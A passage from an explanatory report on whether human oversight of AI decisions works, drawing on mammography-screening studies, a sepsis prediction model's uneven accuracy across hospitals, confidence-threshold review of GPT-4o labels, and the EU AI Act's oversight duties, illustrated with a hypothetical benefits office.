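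PRAIM is an observational study. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, so examinations were not assigned to the groups at random. Because the "normal" tags were visible in the list of examinations, some radiologists read the tagged ones in the AI software and then switched to their old software for the rest. They did this partly because the AI software at first could not enlarge all four images at once. As a result, the comparison group contained more of the suspicious examinations.

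The researchers had to replace their planned analysis. The new one gave more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given who read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI, raw | Without AI, raw | With AI, adjusted | Without AI, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

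The adjustment more than doubled the apparent gain in cancers found, from about 8 to 17.6 percent, and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. The conclusions therefore depend on the adjustment, which may well be right but can correct only for reasons the researchers recorded. If a radiologist switched software because of something she saw in the images that the tag did not reflect, the two groups would still differ. In MASAI, random assignment balanced unrecorded reasons too, apart from chance differences.

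Eisemann and colleagues checked for remaining bias by running the same analysis on a placebo with no real effect. The average result was close to zero (0.8 percent), but its interval ran from about −10 to +12 percent, so the check can't rule out a bias large enough to explain much of the gain.

The software was also updated ten times during PRAIM, and the AI models changed three times. Allowing updates makes the evaluation closer to how hospitals use such products, but the results can't support an envelope for any one version. Vara employees were among the authors. PRAIM is most convincing where its results agree with MASAI's, as they do on the number of cancers found, and it adds evidence from many more sites, radiologists and makes of scanner.

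### A sepsis model that did not transfer

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, so many American hospitals use software that monitors patients' records and alerts staff to possible cases. One of the most widely used models comes from Epic, an electronic health records supplier. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the model's first version. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested the model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and measured an AUROC of 0.63. José Daniel Sánchez cites this result as an example of a deployed model that was poor at distinguishing patients who had the condition from those who didn't.

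*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results from external tests of the first version at other hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Some hospitals would therefore have found the developer's figures accurate, but they could have known this only by testing the model on their own patients.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version of Epic's sepsis model used the same fixed weights at every hospital. In November 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital trains on its own patients. This addresses one cause of the failure, but it gives each hospital a slightly different model. A good record at one hospital is therefore evidence about the training method, and only indirectly about the models at other hospitals.

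The second version of the sepsis model seems better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and reports AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Results still varied considerably between institutions, and staff received many alerts, most of them false. The paper recommends that each hospital test the model locally.

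A model with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alerts because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose that 3 in 100 patients develop sepsis, and that the model alerts staff to 80 percent of them and to 15 percent of everyone else, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.9 allows. Among 1,000 patients, it would produce 24 correct alerts and about 146 false ones, so only one alert in seven would be right. A nurse who learned to ignore the alerts would be right to ignore most of them, but would endanger the patients whose alerts were correct.

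The record also depends on what counts as one case. The model recalculates a patient's risk throughout the stay, but many evaluations use only each patient's highest score. If that score comes after doctors have begun treatment, it could count as a success even though the alert came too late to help. Before relying on a published AUROC, a hospital has to check that the evaluation scored predictions made early enough to act on.

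### Reviewers of AI-written code

The breast screening and sepsis systems are classifiers that produce a score, a tag, a mark or an alert, without a written chain of reasoning. Their results are therefore evidence only about test records and scores, not about whether a caseworker would catch more wrong refusals by reading the five steps on her screen.

Software development is a closer comparison, because programmers review code changes that an AI has written and described. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with experience of code review in 31 countries. Respondents were willing to spend time on an AI-written change if it was limited in scope and came with reasons that fitted the project, evidence of testing beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility afterwards. They did not reject AI-written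 changes on principle.

This is weak evidence about reasoning chains. A description of finished code is closer to an explanation written after the answer, and the survey records what reviewers say they want rather than how many errors they catch. Rahman and colleagues also cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8 percent more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code. The extra rounds could mean the AI's code was worse, reviewers were more careful, or both.

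The respondents' conditions are still useful to the benefits office. They suggest that experienced reviewers want evidence of checks and a colleague who can answer for the work, as well as a good argument.

### Confidence scores and review in public services

Public bodies also use language models to sort text, and some plan to send only uncertain results to a person. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy: what AI assurance needs to establish in public services*, tested this rule with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The model sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics under eight configurations that an organisation might reasonably choose, for example with or without worked examples. Yorke compared the results with labels from human coders.

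The eight configurations were almost equally accurate, from 68.2 to 70.3 percent, but they disagreed about the topic of 24.3 percent of the questions. All of them gave the same label to 908 questions, and 191 of those labels (21 percent) differed from the human one. Some human labels may be wrong, since a question about a women's refuge can reasonably count as crime or as social welfare. Even so, agreement between versions of one model is a poor substitute for checking.

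Yorke then applied the same review rule to every configuration, sending a label to a person if its score, taken from the model's token probabilities, was below 0.99. This rule would send between 0.9 and 41.0 percent of labels to a person, depending on the configuration.

| Configuration | Accuracy of all labels | Sent to a person | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 36.0% | 83.6% |
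| Model reasons before answering | 68.5% | 0.9% | 68.7% |

These figures imply that, in the standard configuration, the rule would catch about 65 percent of the wrong labels and 23 percent of the right ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. When the model reasoned first, the rule could catch at most 3 percent of the wrong labels. The software sometimes read the score at a point before the final answer, which may be one cause. The result therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident in general, but the same fault could easily occur in a real office.

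If the benefits office used such a rule and then told its system to reason before answering, the number of claims that reach a caseworker might fall from 360 in 1,000 to 9 in 1,000. Accuracy would hardly change, so the office would not notice the problem from its usual reports. After any change to the instructions, staff should count how many claims the rule sends to a person and how many errors remain among the rest.

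Yorke did not observe any reviewers, so the experiment shows which cases would reach a person but not what that person would do with them. It also covers only one model and one task. Yorke compared 37 British and European policy documents as well. British guidance describes sending uncertain results to trained reviewers, and one framework recommends testing whether users without technical training can spot invented or off-topic output. But across the documents, organisations are not consistently asked to report how the confidence score is calculated or how the rule for sending cases to reviewers performs.

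The same British framework gives an example in which a system passes if reviewers find more than 80 percent of its sampled outputs acceptable. The benefits system would pass with 95 percent, although only 68 percent of its overseas recommendations are right.

### Whether reviewers can do what the rules expect

Laws and policies often rely on a human reviewer as a safeguard. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and argued that they expect reviewers to have abilities that the evidence suggests people lack. He also warned that the presence of a reviewer can make a faulty system look acceptable. In his view, before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works and let the public examine that evidence.

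Later writers have mostly accepted the criticism but disagreed about what follows from it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, object that the EU's AI Act presents oversight as effective without giving evidence. They distinguish reviewers who make occasional mistakes from reviewers who lack the understanding to recognise a certain kind of failure. Further review can reduce the occasional mistakes, but it doesn't supply the missing understanding. In the benefits office, a second caseworker might notice a wrong sum that the first overlooked, but if neither knows how foreign pensions work, both will approve the same error.

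Gaube and colleagues are more hopeful, although they agree that oversight is sometimes beyond human ability and that bad design can create an illusion of control. They would judge oversight by whether it reduces harm, and they divide it into several levels. One person reviews single cases as they arrive, while others look at results over weeks and can retrain or redesign the system. This answers part of Green's objection. A caseworker couldn't tell from one claim that a third of overseas recommendations are wrong, but a colleague with the results of 100 such claims could. The later review doesn't help claimants whose cases come up before anyone has collected those results.

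MASAI is a better answer because it measured outcomes instead of assuming them. Radiologists who worked with the AI found more cancers, with no sign of more false alarms. But they were specialists doing a task with a clear target, and 12 of the 16 read at least 5,000 examinations a year. Green's criticism still applies to policies that assume a caseworker reading legal and financial arguments would get similar results.

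The medical evidence on such work is less encouraging. José Daniel Sánchez found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, which used written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 92 percent. In another trial, doctors who had AI training still followed the AI's wrong advice. These are single studies, and the first used a model several generations old, but they show that neither a strong model nor a training course guarantees good joint decisions.

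### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems. The benefits system would very probably count as one, because Annex III of the Act lists systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Yorke notes that a public body may itself be the provider if it builds a tool on a model it has bought.

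Three articles determine most of what a reviewer would learn about a system.

| Article | Main duty of the provider |
|---|---|
| 13 | Supply instructions for use that let the deployer interpret the output, including the system's accuracy and the circumstances known to affect it |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it, notice anomalies, resist automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system |
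| 15 | Reach an appropriate and consistent level of accuracy, and declare that level and the measures used in the instructions |

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 also requires the deployer to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In some circumstances, the deployer must suspend use if it finds a risk.

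These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

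The Act leaves most of the measuring to the provider. Article 9 requires tests against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, but names none. Yorke adds that for many of the uses in Annex III, the provider also assesses whether its own system conforms to the Act. There is good reason to let providers choose their measures and thresholds, since a limit suited to housing claims would make no sense for border control. But a provider could then satisfy the wording of the Act with figures that are of little use to the person reviewing a claim.

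### What a reviewer would still lack

The most serious gap is in reporting accuracy for particular kinds of case. For the woman with the foreign pension, the caseworker needs the 32 percent error rate on overseas claims, but the instructions might give only the overall accuracy of 95 percent. Article 13 requires providers to report performance on specific groups of people "when appropriate". Overseas records, however, are a feature of the file rather than the person, and a provider that had tested the system by age and sex might never look at them. The provider might list foreign documents among the circumstances that affect accuracy without giving a number.

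The figures may also be wrong for the office's own claims. A provider can meet the Act's requirement to declare accuracy without reporting calibration. If it does report calibration, it will normally have measured it on its own test cases, and the sepsis results show how far performance can vary between hospitals. The office would therefore still have to recalibrate the stated confidence on its own claims.

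Checks on reasoning have the least support. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies in the operation of the system as a whole. It doesn't require a provider to show how often a contradiction in a reasoning chain accompanies a wrong answer or a right one. A provider could therefore offer the two income figures on the woman's screen as an aid to oversight without having measured the hit rate or false-alarm rate of such contradictions.

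Yorke proposes a short assurance record that could fill some of these gaps. It would state the version and configuration tested, the cases included and left out, and the rule that sends cases to a person. It would also list who assessed the system, what would trigger further action, and which properties remain untested. Yorke has not tested whether such a record improves decisions. The benefits office's record could show error rates separately for routine and overseas claims, give the local accuracy of each band of stated confidence, and mark the anomaly check as untested until staff have measured its hit rate and false-alarm rate.
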